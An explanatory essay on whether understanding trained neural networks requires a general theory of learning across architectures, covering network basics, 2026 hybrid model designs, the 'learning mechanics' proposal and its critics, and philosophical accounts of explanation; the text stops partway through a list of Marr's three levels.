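# Whether understanding a neural network requires a theory that holds across architectures

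## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers design the chain, but a training procedure sets the numbers in it by repeatedly adjusting them using examples. A large language model has billions or even trillions of these numbers. The finished network may work very well even though its designers cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

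Researchers disagree about what it would take to close that gap. A network's *architecture* is the fixed plan of which operations it applies to its input, in what order and with what connections. Architectures change quickly. In 2019 Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* reported that an older design, the recurrent network, seemed to work best for language. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now use another design, the transformer, and many of the newest open models combine transformer parts with other components. An explanation that fits only one design may be out of date within a few years. Some researchers conclude that we understand how networks work only when one theory of learning covers all of them. The mathematician Boris Hanin, speaking to Quanta, compared neural networks to steam engines, which engineers built and improved before thermodynamics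 explained how engines of any kind work. Others hold that we can understand a trained network by studying that network itself, whatever designs come later, or that a theory general enough to cover every design would explain too little about any one network.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network does its arithmetic in *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on. Each place in the list is a *unit* (or neuron), and the number in it is the unit's activity. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in these computations. A weight between two units sets how much the activity of one raises or lowers the activity of the other. A deep network has many layers, and a wide one has many units in each layer.

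Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a learning system down into architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is a formula f(x; θ), which gives an output for any input x once the weights, written together as θ, have values. The data are examples, usually inputs paired with the desired outputs. The task takes the form of a *loss* L(θ), a single number that grows as the network's outputs on the data depart from the desired ones. The learning rule is some version of *gradient descent*:

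θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t is the training step. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, so subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales the size of the change.

Suppose a network has a single weight that multiplies its input. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the network outputs 6. If the desired output is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is also 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves to 2.18, the output rises to 6.54, and the loss drops to about 6.05. Training a large model repeats this for many steps, updating billions of weights at once on a batch of examples each time.

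Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same training procedure produce different networks. A *trained model* is one such network with its final weights. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activity and gradient during training. In their view, networks are hard to understand because the ingredients of training interact nonlinearly in a vast number of variables, and nobody has a simple description of real data.

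### Four architectures

In a *fully connected network*, or multilayer perceptron, every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer therefore turns its input x into σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b holds the constants. (Without σ, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.) The last layer's activities are the output. The design doesn't use the arrangement of the input. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a list of 10,000 numbers, and the network would learn just as well if the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same way. A first layer of 1,000 units needs ten million weights for pictures of this size.

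A *convolutional network* keeps the layout of the picture. Each unit receives input only from a small patch, such as three by three pixels, and the same nine weights are used for every patch. Sliding these weights across the picture produces a map of where a pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. One layer computes many such maps, each with its own small set of weights. The next layer takes these maps as input, so later units respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Barez and colleagues recount that when Zeiler and Fergus visualized AlexNet, an early and successful image classifier, in 2014, they saw that the first layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns. One or more fully connected layers usually turn the last maps into a label.

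A *transformer* works on sequences. Text arrives as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every layer then updates each vector in two steps. The *attention* step brings in information from other positions, in most language models only from earlier ones. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It scores the current position's query against the keys of the other positions, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. Several *attention heads* do this side by side, each with its own weights. Then a small fully connected network (the MLP) transforms each vector by itself. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

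h′ = h + attention(h)
new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives a probability for every possible next token. Apart from some rescaling, that vector is the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of every head and every MLP. Barez and colleagues cite this additive structure as one reason transformers lend themselves to study from the inside. Other architectures may not have this structure.

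A *state-space model* reads a sequence strictly in order and carries a memory of fixed size forward. In its basic form, a layer computes

sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ
yₜ = C sₜ

where xₜ is the current token's vector, sₜ the memory after that token and yₜ the layer's output. A governs how the old memory persists, B what the new token writes into it, and C what the layer reads out. Stacked layers of this kind, with other transformations between them, lead to next-token probabilities just as in a transformer. Early versions applied the same A, B and C at every step. In Mamba, the best-known member of the family, the current token adjusts them, which lets the network hold on to one word and let another fade. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe the bargain: the memory does not grow with the text, but past tokens no longer exist as separate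 entries that the network could look up. A transformer keeps an entry for every token and pays for it, since the number of comparisons in reading a text grows with the square of its length.

### What models use in 2026

Two variants of the transformer's parts appear in nearly every recent model report. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values while each keeps its own queries, which saves memory. A *mixture-of-experts* layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, so most of the weights are unused at any moment. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion weights at a time. Kimi (2026) announced its K3 model with 896 experts, of which 16 are active. One version of Google's Gemma 4 picks eight of 128 experts and adds one that every token shares, according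 to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. Amazon also labels its open model Ergo a mixture of experts.

NVIDIA's larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines almost everything described in this section in one network. Its 108 layers include Mamba layers, attention layers in which 64 query heads share two sets of keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers that use 22 of 512 experts. According to the published dimensions, an attention layer stores 512 numbers for each token (two keys and two values of 128 numbers each), while a Mamba layer stores about 2.1 million numbers however long the text is. The two layers store the same amount at 4,096 tokens, and at the model's limit of a million tokens the attention layer stores roughly 250 times as much.

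Such mixtures are now usual among the models for which Tan and colleagues found public documentation. They count a model as a hybrid if it combines more than one kind of attention or memory. By that definition, hybrids made up none of their six records from 2022 and 2023, 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 from 2026, up to late September. Many of these hybrids combine only two kinds of attention, but five of eleven leading models with downloadable weights contain layers with a fixed-size memory, with about three such layers for every attention layer. These layers are close relatives of state-space models, and the survey classes them as "linear attention". All eleven models keep some means of looking up individual tokens, and one, K2-Horizon, uses plain grouped-query attention throughout. Tan and colleagues chose their sample by hand, so the proportions are rough and provide little information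 about closed models. Still, the trend away from a single standard design is clear enough, and an account of attention alone now covers only some of the layers in several of the best open models.

### What researchers look for inside a network

A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity a network produces for a given input. Researchers compare representations across inputs, layers and whole networks.

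A *feature* is, loosely, a property of the input that the network encodes in that activity, such as the text being in French or a curve bending to the left. The precise definition is in dispute. A feature often doesn't correspond to a single unit, because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activities, which are fixed combinations of many units. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activity, not necessarily a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and changes the model's behaviour in the matching way when somebody strengthens or suppresses it. Even this definition leaves room for doubt. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in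 other places and forms.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts in a trained model that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. The parts may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and the connections carry information between them. One common test is whether a small set of parts alone reproduces the model's performance on a collection of examples. The definition applies to any network, but a circuit made of attention heads has no literal counterpart in a network without attention. Experiments are needed to find out whether some other set of parts does the same job there.

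*Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions more often than others that also fit the data. A large network can fit its training examples in countless ways that differ on new inputs, so the bias matters a great deal for *generalization*, good performance on data that the network was not trained on. For example, a convolutional layer is a special case of a fully connected layer, with most weights at zero and the rest repeated from patch to patch. A large enough fully connected network could therefore compute everything that a convolutional one computes. But nothing in its design pushes gradient descent towards that pattern of weights, which is built into the convolutional network. Capacity alone therefore does little to determine which solution a network learns. Quanta describes a 1989 proof that a single layer with unlimited units can perform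 any task, but adds that such networks are extremely hard to train.

### Three questions about how networks work

"We know almost nothing about how neural networks actually work", Hanin told Quanta in 2019. The complaint covers at least three questions:

1. How does training work in general, whatever the architecture?
2. How do networks of one architecture work?
3. How does one trained model produce its outputs?

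Gradient descent lowers a network's loss on the training examples, but it is not obvious why the trained network so often does well on new ones. This puzzle arises in training generally, as do regularities in how the loss falls as networks grow. A *general theory of learning* would solve the puzzle for many architectures at once. The most explicit recent attempt is the "learning mechanics" proposed by Simon and colleagues, a theory of training modelled on physics.

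Some questions about an architecture can be answered before any training begins. Quanta describes Jesse Johnson's proof that a fully connected network whose layers are no wider than its number of inputs cannot draw a closed border around a cluster of points, however many layers it has. For points on a plane, which have two coordinates, the layers need at least three units. David Rolnick and Max Tegmark proved that for a problem with 100 input variables, two layers with 2¹⁰ units can match a single layer with 2¹⁰⁰. A question of the same kind about state-space models is what their fixed-size memory must lose as a text gets longer.

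The reason a particular model gets a particular sum wrong lies in that model's specific weights. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the search for features, circuits and algorithms inside trained models, works mostly at the level of individual models.

An answer at one level may not apply at another. Johnson's theorem rules out certain borders for every narrow network, but it doesn't help identify which borders a wide network has learned. Conversely, a complete account of one model's circuits doesn't establish whether a second training run, starting from different random weights, would have produced the same circuits.

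### Three claims about a general theory

The dispute over a theory that holds across architectures also mixes several claims. One is that such a theory is *possible*, meaning that some substantive truths about learning hold across different designs. Results that researchers found in one architecture and then confirmed in a very different one support this claim. The claim would be weaker if each regularity turned out to hold only in the design where researchers first found it, or if whatever held across designs was too vague to predict anything.

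A stronger claim is that the theory is *necessary*, so that nobody can understand a trained model without it. One clear case of a model that people understood without any general theory would refute this. Whether a case qualifies depends on what counts as understanding. A theory can also be useful without being necessary, since a theory of training might save an investigator years of work on a model that they could have understood without it.

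The last claim is that the theory would be *sufficient*, meaning that anyone who had it could understand any trained model, given the model's architecture, data and training record. This claim could be false even if the theory were correct. For example, a law might predict a model's loss to three decimal places without explaining how the model adds two numbers.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone could consistently think a general theory possible and well worth having, but neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a particular model. Someone could also consistently think it necessary but impossible, in which case we could never understand trained networks. Evidence for one claim is also not always evidence for another. A law that holds in both transformers and convolutional networks supports the possibility of a general theory, but it does not show that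 anyone needs the law to explain what a particular transformer does.

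## The case for a theory that holds across architectures, and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues published a paper arguing mainly that a general theory of learning is possible. Engineers write the equations of training themselves, whereas physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observation. If complexity is the only obstacle to understanding networks, the argument depends on whether researchers can reduce it, and the paper collects five bodies of work in which they have done so to some extent.

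### Five ways to reduce the complexity

Some networks are simple enough to solve exactly. In a *deep linear network*, each layer only multiplies and adds, without the nonlinear function σ. Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently. In the smallest example, the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the data call for multiplication by some number s. Let a = w₁w₂ be the factor learned so far. If the loss is ½(s − a)², the steps are very small and the two weights start out equal, gradient descent follows

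da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The growth rate of a depends on a itself, so learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at s. Starting from a = 0.001, the network gets halfway to s = 4 at about time 1.0 and halfway to s = 1 at about time 3.5. A single layer with one weight gets halfway at about 0.7 in both cases. A larger linear network splits its task into several components, each with its own s. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, for suitable data and starting weights, each component follows an equation of this type, so the network learns the strongest components first. Simon and colleagues see a similar order in ordinary networks, which often learn simple functions before complicated ones. This order may help them generalize, if the strong components are signal and the weak ones mostly noise.

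The same tiny network also has a conserved quantity, w₁² − w₂², which stays constant throughout training. Kunin and others traced such conservation laws to symmetries, which also explain conserved quantities in physics. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂, for example, leaves this network's output unchanged. Other architectures have different symmetries. Rotating the queries and keys of an attention head together leaves its scores unchanged, which gives attention its own conserved quantity. (The laws are exact only for infinitely small training steps, and ordinary training breaks them slightly and predictably.) The same principle therefore covers many architectures, and the architecture determines which quantities are conserved. But we can't tell from a conserved quantity what the network has learned.

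Another approach is to study what happens as some quantity, such as a network's width, grows without limit. A hundred gas molecules in a box are hard to describe, but a short formula describes a roomful of gas. Very wide networks simplify in a comparable way, and the theory of these networks led to a rule for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones.

Researchers have also found simple laws by experiment. The best-known laws relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Another is *neural collapse*, which appears late in the training of an image classifier. The last hidden layer's responses to pictures of one class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages of the different classes end up equally far apart. Theorists later derived this arrangement from a standard loss combined with a mild penalty on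 large weights.

The fourth body of work studies *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose before training. Two of them are the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step). If an engineer doubles both and halves the number of steps, simple gradient descent takes almost the same path. Simon and colleagues compare such results to the Reynolds number, which combines four properties of a fluid in a pipe and predicts whether the flow will be turbulent, even though nobody has solved the flow itself.

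The last is universality. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images once researchers match their computation, data and training recipe. More strikingly, diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures differed. In a podcast from Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, Kunin said that without universality a theory would be very hard to build, "because every different model would require its own theory".

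Kunin described the diffusion experiment as a comparison of networks trained on different datasets, but the paper's illustration compares architectures. Josh Albrecht of Imbue pointed out that the datasets would have to resemble each other, since a model that had seen only red pictures could hardly agree with one that had seen only blue ones. Kunin's argument also relies on more universality than a theory needs. Planets follow different orbits under one law of gravity, and the conserved quantities above differ between architectures although one principle explains them all. A general theory would be easier to find if different networks behaved identically, but one could still exist if their differences followed from the architecture in some regular way.

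The evidence is also patchier than the title of the paper suggests. Each of the two main families of solvable models leaves out something essential. One can learn only linear functions of its input, and the other doesn't develop new features. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified account of fully nonlinear learning has emerged. In the podcast, Jamie Simon called the results "pockets" of order and said he hopes they will widen and join up within about a decade.

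### Seven requirements

The proposed name, learning mechanics, refers to the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. In training, gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights. Simon and colleagues list seven properties that the finished theory should have:

1. *Fundamental*: it starts from the equations of training, and any assumption made along the way must eventually follow from them.
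2. *Mathematical*: it makes unambiguous statements about quantities.
3. *Predictive*: simple, repeatable experiments can confirm or refute it.
4. *Comprehensive*: it describes the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights in a single picture, though without every detail.
5. *Intuitive*: it favours simple insight over technical difficulty.
6. *Useful*: it reduces trial and error in choosing settings, helps with the design of datasets and gives AI safety work a firmer basis.
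7. *Humble*: it states openly where it stops working.

In the last item, Simon and colleagues concede that they expect the theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. They accept this limit in exchange for a simple picture of large, realistic networks. Theories in physics have such limits too. But researchers can analyze small networks trained on artificial tasks most completely, so a theory that doesn't apply to them loses some of its best tests. Kunin's own work suggests that the limit is not fixed. He studies how networks acquire features in algebraic tasks with known solutions, hoping that the same account will later apply to tasks with unknown solutions.

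### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues distinguish three levels of studying a neural network. Learning mechanics is meant to be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability is the biology, since it dissects trained models and describes their parts. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is the psychology. They expect all three to be necessary and admit that the physics alone will be too low-level to deal with meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it.

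Biologists made some discoveries without atomic physics. William Harvey worked out in the 1620s that the heart pumps blood in a circuit, long before anybody had a usable theory of atoms. Other biological explanations may depend on physics. In the Imbue podcast, Jamie Simon said that explaining thought from quantum physics alone is very difficult, but that explaining why neurons fire without atomic physics is impossible. If the analogy to neural networks holds, researchers should be able to discover some things about trained models now, but will need a theory of training to discover others.

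Simon and colleagues suggest that some questions in interpretability might have to wait for a theory of training. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions in activation space, that features and circuits sit in identifiable parts of the network, that each of them matters for only a few inputs, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could determine when these assumptions hold. It could also explain why a given circuit forms. Simon and colleagues hope that it will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology.

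Some people who work on circuits feel the same need. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete to survive gradient descent, but came to think that it takes for granted what most needs explaining, which is what separates one circuit from the rest of the network. The essay calls for a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of and imagines a "fundamental theory of interpretability". A theory of training might supply the concepts this requires, but so might a closer study of trained models.

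### One application and a stricter standard

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical review posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the paper, accepts that there will be *some* theory but finds the evidence for its usefulness and breadth much weaker. Most of the work so far has explained phenomena that experimenters already knew about. The one notable application is a set of rules for transferring settings from small networks to large ones, which the reviewer says engineers could have found by experiment or with a toy model. Jamie Simon told Imbue that the method was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and is now part of how people think about enlarging models. The two sides agree that the method works but disagree about how much credit the theory deserves. Neither gives much evidence about what the large laboratories do.

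The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", so it could not be used to audit one. Even if it succeeded completely, the reviewer argues, it would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole. This seems right for large language models, and the paper hardly disputes it. The paper leaves particular algorithms to interpretability and points to "local theories" of small parts of the training process, which can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole model. But the objection is too strong for small tasks. Kunin and Jamie Simon proved which features should emerge in networks that learn a certain kind of arithmetic, and those features are a good part of the algorithm. They could prove this because they knew the structure of the task, and nobody has such knowledge of the text that a language model learns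 from.

Within days the reviewer partly retreated. After going back to the literature on very wide networks, the reviewer found a tradition that several groups had built up over years, with predictions that experiments could have refuted and instead confirmed. The earlier verdict had treated most of this as the achievement of one gifted researcher, Greg Yang. But the reviewer still considered a stronger kind of theory far from established, one that would explain

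1. why gradient descent generalizes in networks with far more weights than they need to fit their training data,
2. why particular architectural choices work, and
3. which particular features a network learns.

The first of these demands led to an argument in the comments. *Singular learning theory* starts from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Simpler functions tend to correspond to more settings, so they take up more of the space of weights, and one commenter suggested that gradient descent generalizes because it finds them first. Others replied that the mathematics describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings at once, and that nobody has shown that gradient descent behaves the same way. A strong preference for certain functions also doesn't explain generalization without an account of why those functions suit real data.

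A theory that relies on universality cannot easily explain why the choice of architecture matters. If transformers and convolutional networks do much the same thing, the similarity cannot explain why engineers benefit from choosing one over the other. The theory would have to include the architecture as a variable and derive the differences, and there has been little progress on this for realistic networks. Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides with references up to 2025, lists the effect of depth in fully connected networks and a replacement for the transformer among the open problems. He writes that mathematicians have some understanding of what a third layer adds to two but none of what happens beyond three, so current theory gives no practical guidance. He includes the analysis of existing methods among the possible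 roles of theory, with the warning "Accept being left behind."

Telgarsky describes how narrow the proven cases of feature learning are. In one of them, every input is a long list of positive and negative numbers of equal size, and the label depends only on whether the first two have the same sign. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that a two-layer network can pick out these two numbers and therefore needs fewer examples than a comparison model whose features are fixed. The proof no longer works if the label depends on three numbers, or if the network starts from the usual random weights. For practical fully connected networks and transformers, the question is open. In August 2026, Mainali agreed in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* that no general theory yet explains which features a nonlinear network learns. He works through a case that Rubin and collaborators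 solved, in which the answer depends on a single direction in the input. The hidden weights at first point equally in all directions, but at a certain threshold, groups of them line up with the useful one. This is a derivation of feature learning, but a language model has to learn far more than one direction.

In the discussion of another post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a commenter complained that learning mechanics had lowered its aims so far that it had become uninteresting. The commenter argued that any theory meant to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a new insight comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, and gave the age of the sun as an example. Lord Kelvin could not have calculated it correctly with nineteenth-century physics, however long he worked, because he knew nothing of the process that powers the sun.

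Simon and colleagues respond to the more general complaint that decades of effort have produced no theory. They write that deep learning became successful only recently, so there are new phenomena to study and many more people studying them, and that the major sciences also took decades. These are good reasons for patience, but they would apply equally to a field that was missing its central idea.

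### A theory of networks or a theory of data

Other critics think that researchers are studying the wrong object. Networks of many designs succeed on the same data, so the explanation of their success may lie mainly in the data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that sophisticated mathematics about networks has been very hard to connect to the best language models, which suggests that most of the complexity is elsewhere. The commenter drew a comparison with the physics of materials. Almost anything behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the load at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the details of that piece. A theory of networks might likewise capture the coarse properties they all share and miss what makes a particular model capable.

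The commenter also appealed to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It concerns learning when every possible pattern in the data is equally likely. Suppose a learner has to answer a yes-or-no question about eight possible inputs and has seen the correct answers for five. The other three answers have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, all of which fit the five known examples. Any prediction the learner makes for one of the unseen inputs is correct in four of the eight combinations. Averaged over all eight, the learner gets 1.5 of the three unseen answers right, the same as by tossing a coin. Every method has this same average, so one that does better on some combinations must do worse on others.

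Real networks do far better than chance on new data, so real data must favour some patterns over others. The theorem supports the critics to that extent. Simon and colleagues accept the point and list several regularities that very different kinds of data share. Images and sounds both have similar structure at large and small scales, and in nearly every language a few words are very common while most are rare. But the theorem also implies that a learner must favour the patterns found in real data, or it would fail on them however regular they were. The reviewer replied that a rock can't generalize from any amount of data. Generalization depends on a match between the data and the learner's inductive bias, so a theory of either one alone could not explain it.

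The theorem leaves open which of the two theories would have to be longer, because that depends on how much learners differ. If all successful architectures have nearly the same bias, a short theory could describe it once for all of them, and most of what distinguishes one trained model from another would come from the data. Jamie Simon leans toward this view. He noted in the Imbue podcast that a fairly short program describes a transformer, and that the gains come from the dataset. Kunin called data probably the most important piece of the puzzle and said that theorists often leave it until last. On this view, the two camps are close. A theory that held across architectures would exist, but it would explain little about a particular model until somebody added a theory of its data.

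Nobody has a theory of data either. The commenter who asked for one noted that writing a program in Ruby is plainly more like writing one in Python than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how anyone could work this out in a principled way given only a loss function for each task. The reviewer doubted the inference, because a theory of data need not succeed even if theories of networks have failed, and there may be no compact explanation to find.

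### Whether AI will get there first

The last objection in the paper is that AI will understand itself before people do, so human theorists are wasting their time. Simon and colleagues make three replies. First, theory is already useful. Second, AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and in isolation, and breakthroughs will more probably come from people working with it. Third, people will need a theory they can follow themselves if they are to oversee AI systems. The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* thought this was the paper's weakest answer to its critics, largely because of doubts about the first reply.

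The second assumption, that AI will only ever assist people in the theory of learning, is harder to rely on. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems have since moved on from contest problems to open research questions.

Still, an Olympiad problem has an exact statement, so everyone knows what would count as a solution. Only some of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list are stated that exactly. One of these is to find a way to predict, before any training, how fast the loss will fall as a model grows. Anyone could test a proposed answer by experiment, and AI may well find one before people do. Other problems are to say what a feature is, or in what sense two networks have similar representations. Solving these largely means choosing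 a good definition, and people have to agree that it captures what they wanted to know. The second reply is more convincing for these problems, though only while AI systems are worse than people at proposing definitions.

The reply about oversight requires that people can understand the theory, whoever finds it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes an excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins on this problem. Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this a "dystopia of future science", but thinks that tools, possibly AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to teach people what a network has learned. She gave chess grandmasters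 puzzles built around concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without explaining the concepts in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves, though it was difficult to judge how completely they had understood them.

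## What would count as understanding a trained network

The difficulty of judging how much the grandmasters had understood also affects the dispute about a general theory. Whether understanding a trained network requires such a theory depends on what understanding is, and scientists and philosophers have given several answers. These are easier to compare on a very small network.

### A network with two hidden units

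The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A purely linear network can't compute it. If such a network outputs 0 for two zeros and 1 when either input is on alone, it must output 2 when both are on. Two hidden units solve the problem. With ReLU as the usual name for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
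h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero unless both are on, when the output layer subtracts two from the count. This explanation covers every step from input to output and predicts the effect of altering the network. Changing the second unit's output weight from −2 to −1 gives the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the function OR. The explanation doesn't need a theory of learning, since an engineer could have set the weights by hand.

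The explanation leaves open why training would find these weights. The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) also computes XOR, by taking the absolute difference between the inputs. Both networks make no errors on the four cases, so they have the same loss. Training can also fail. If the random starting weights leave both hidden units at zero for all four inputs, the gradient is zero and the weights never change. Predicting the result of a run requires knowing the starting weights and the path that gradient descent takes from them.

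### Short descriptions

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people need a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to write one. A network that plays Go well has to contain that complexity, and they expect the same of networks that recognize objects, because much of what people know about objects doesn't follow from anything simpler, such as the fact that clowns often hold balloons. At the time, researchers could not easily compress a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret even the compressed versions.

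Fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the training recipe for a network with millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, we understand networks best through the architecture, loss and learning rule that produce them. Someone who knows the recipe can vary it to solve new problems, whereas they thought the finished weights were of little use beyond the original task. That last point now looks wrong, since people adapt the published weights of language models to many other tasks. They also say that a good account of a trained network would let a programmer write an equally capable network directly, without any training. We can do this for the XOR network but are not close to doing it for any large model.

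Someone can follow every line of the training code and still not know what it will produce, which is a problem for the view that understanding a network means understanding its recipe. The few lines needed to train the XOR network don't show which of the two solutions a run will reach. A theory of learning is supposed to explain how the recipe leads to the result. But a recipe always specifies a particular architecture, so this view of understanding doesn't by itself require one theory for all architectures.

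Lillicrap and Kording also question the comparison with a gas. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Brain cells may all differ, and their connections reflect the animal's whole life. The objection also partly applies to trained networks. When training starts, the weights are random and the units in a layer are about as interchangeable as atoms, which theories of very wide networks use. By the end of training, each unit may do something different, and a description based on averages can leave out the algorithm.

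Researchers sometimes find a compact description of a trained network. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) recounts how, in 2017, Gonçalves and Welchman trained a convolutional network to judge depth from pairs of pictures, one for each eye. To do this, the network has to match points in one picture with points in the other. When Gonçalves and Welchman traced the strength and sign of the trained weights, they found that the network mainly used negative weights to suppress false matches. This was surprising, because one would expect it to use positive weights to find correct ones. Nobody could rebuild the network from this description, but it conveys the network's strategy.

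### Many cases or working parts

Water turns to steam because heat speeds up its molecules until they overcome the forces between them. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) proposed that such explanations increase our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. The motion of molecules accounts for steam and also for the pressure of gases, so one assumption replaces several. Understanding requires more than the ability to predict, since a falling barometer lets us predict a storm without understanding why it occurs. It also differs from familiarity, because most people are familiar with refrigerators and have little idea how they work. Philip Kitcher later developed a different version of Friedman's idea, in which we understand more when a few patterns of argument let us derive many conclusions.

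Unificationism is the account of understanding most favourable to a general theory. If a single principle covered convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models, a unificationist would count that as a large gain in understanding, and the explanation of one XOR network as a very small one. However, Friedman was concerned with general regularities, and he thought explanations of particular events were comparatively rare in the physical sciences. Why one model gets one sum wrong is the kind of question he mostly set aside. Unification also doesn't have to extend across architectures, since a mechanism that accounts for a hundred behaviours of one model replaces a hundred separate facts about it.

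Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argue in *Thinking About Mechanisms* that explaining a phenomenon means describing how it comes about. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organized so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to a result. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. A complete description, such as the XOR account, has no missing steps. If we know that A leads to B but not what A does to bring B about, the explanation is incomplete.

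Mechanisms in this sense don't depend on universal laws. Machamer and colleagues point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, yet biologists can work out how a protein would change if a single DNA base were different. They limited their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether other sciences work the same way. If neural network research does, researchers can explain a transformer through its attention heads and a Mamba model through its memory, even if the two explanations have nothing in common.

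### How far an explanation reaches

The philosopher James Woodward asks over what range of changes an explanation holds. The rule that a spring's pull grows in proportion to its stretch explains a good deal, but it fails when the spring is stretched too far. Similarly, the description of h₂ as a detector for "both inputs on" is correct for zeros and ones but can fail for other numbers, whereas the formula for h₂ holds for any numbers. For example, if x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, h₂ equals 2 although only one input is on.

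An explanation may also hold or fail to hold when the architecture changes. If the hidden units squared their inputs instead of applying ReLU, the same weights would no longer compute XOR. The original explanation would then be useless, though it was never about that network. A law of training that held for both kinds of unit would cover more architectures, but it might not predict what happens if the −2 becomes −1. Woodward's standard therefore doesn't rank general theories above particular ones until somebody specifies which changes matter.

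Explanations also differ in level. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information:

1. *Computational*: what problem does it solve, and why?
2. *Algorithmic*: what representations and steps does it use?
3. *Implementation*: how does the physical device carry out those steps?

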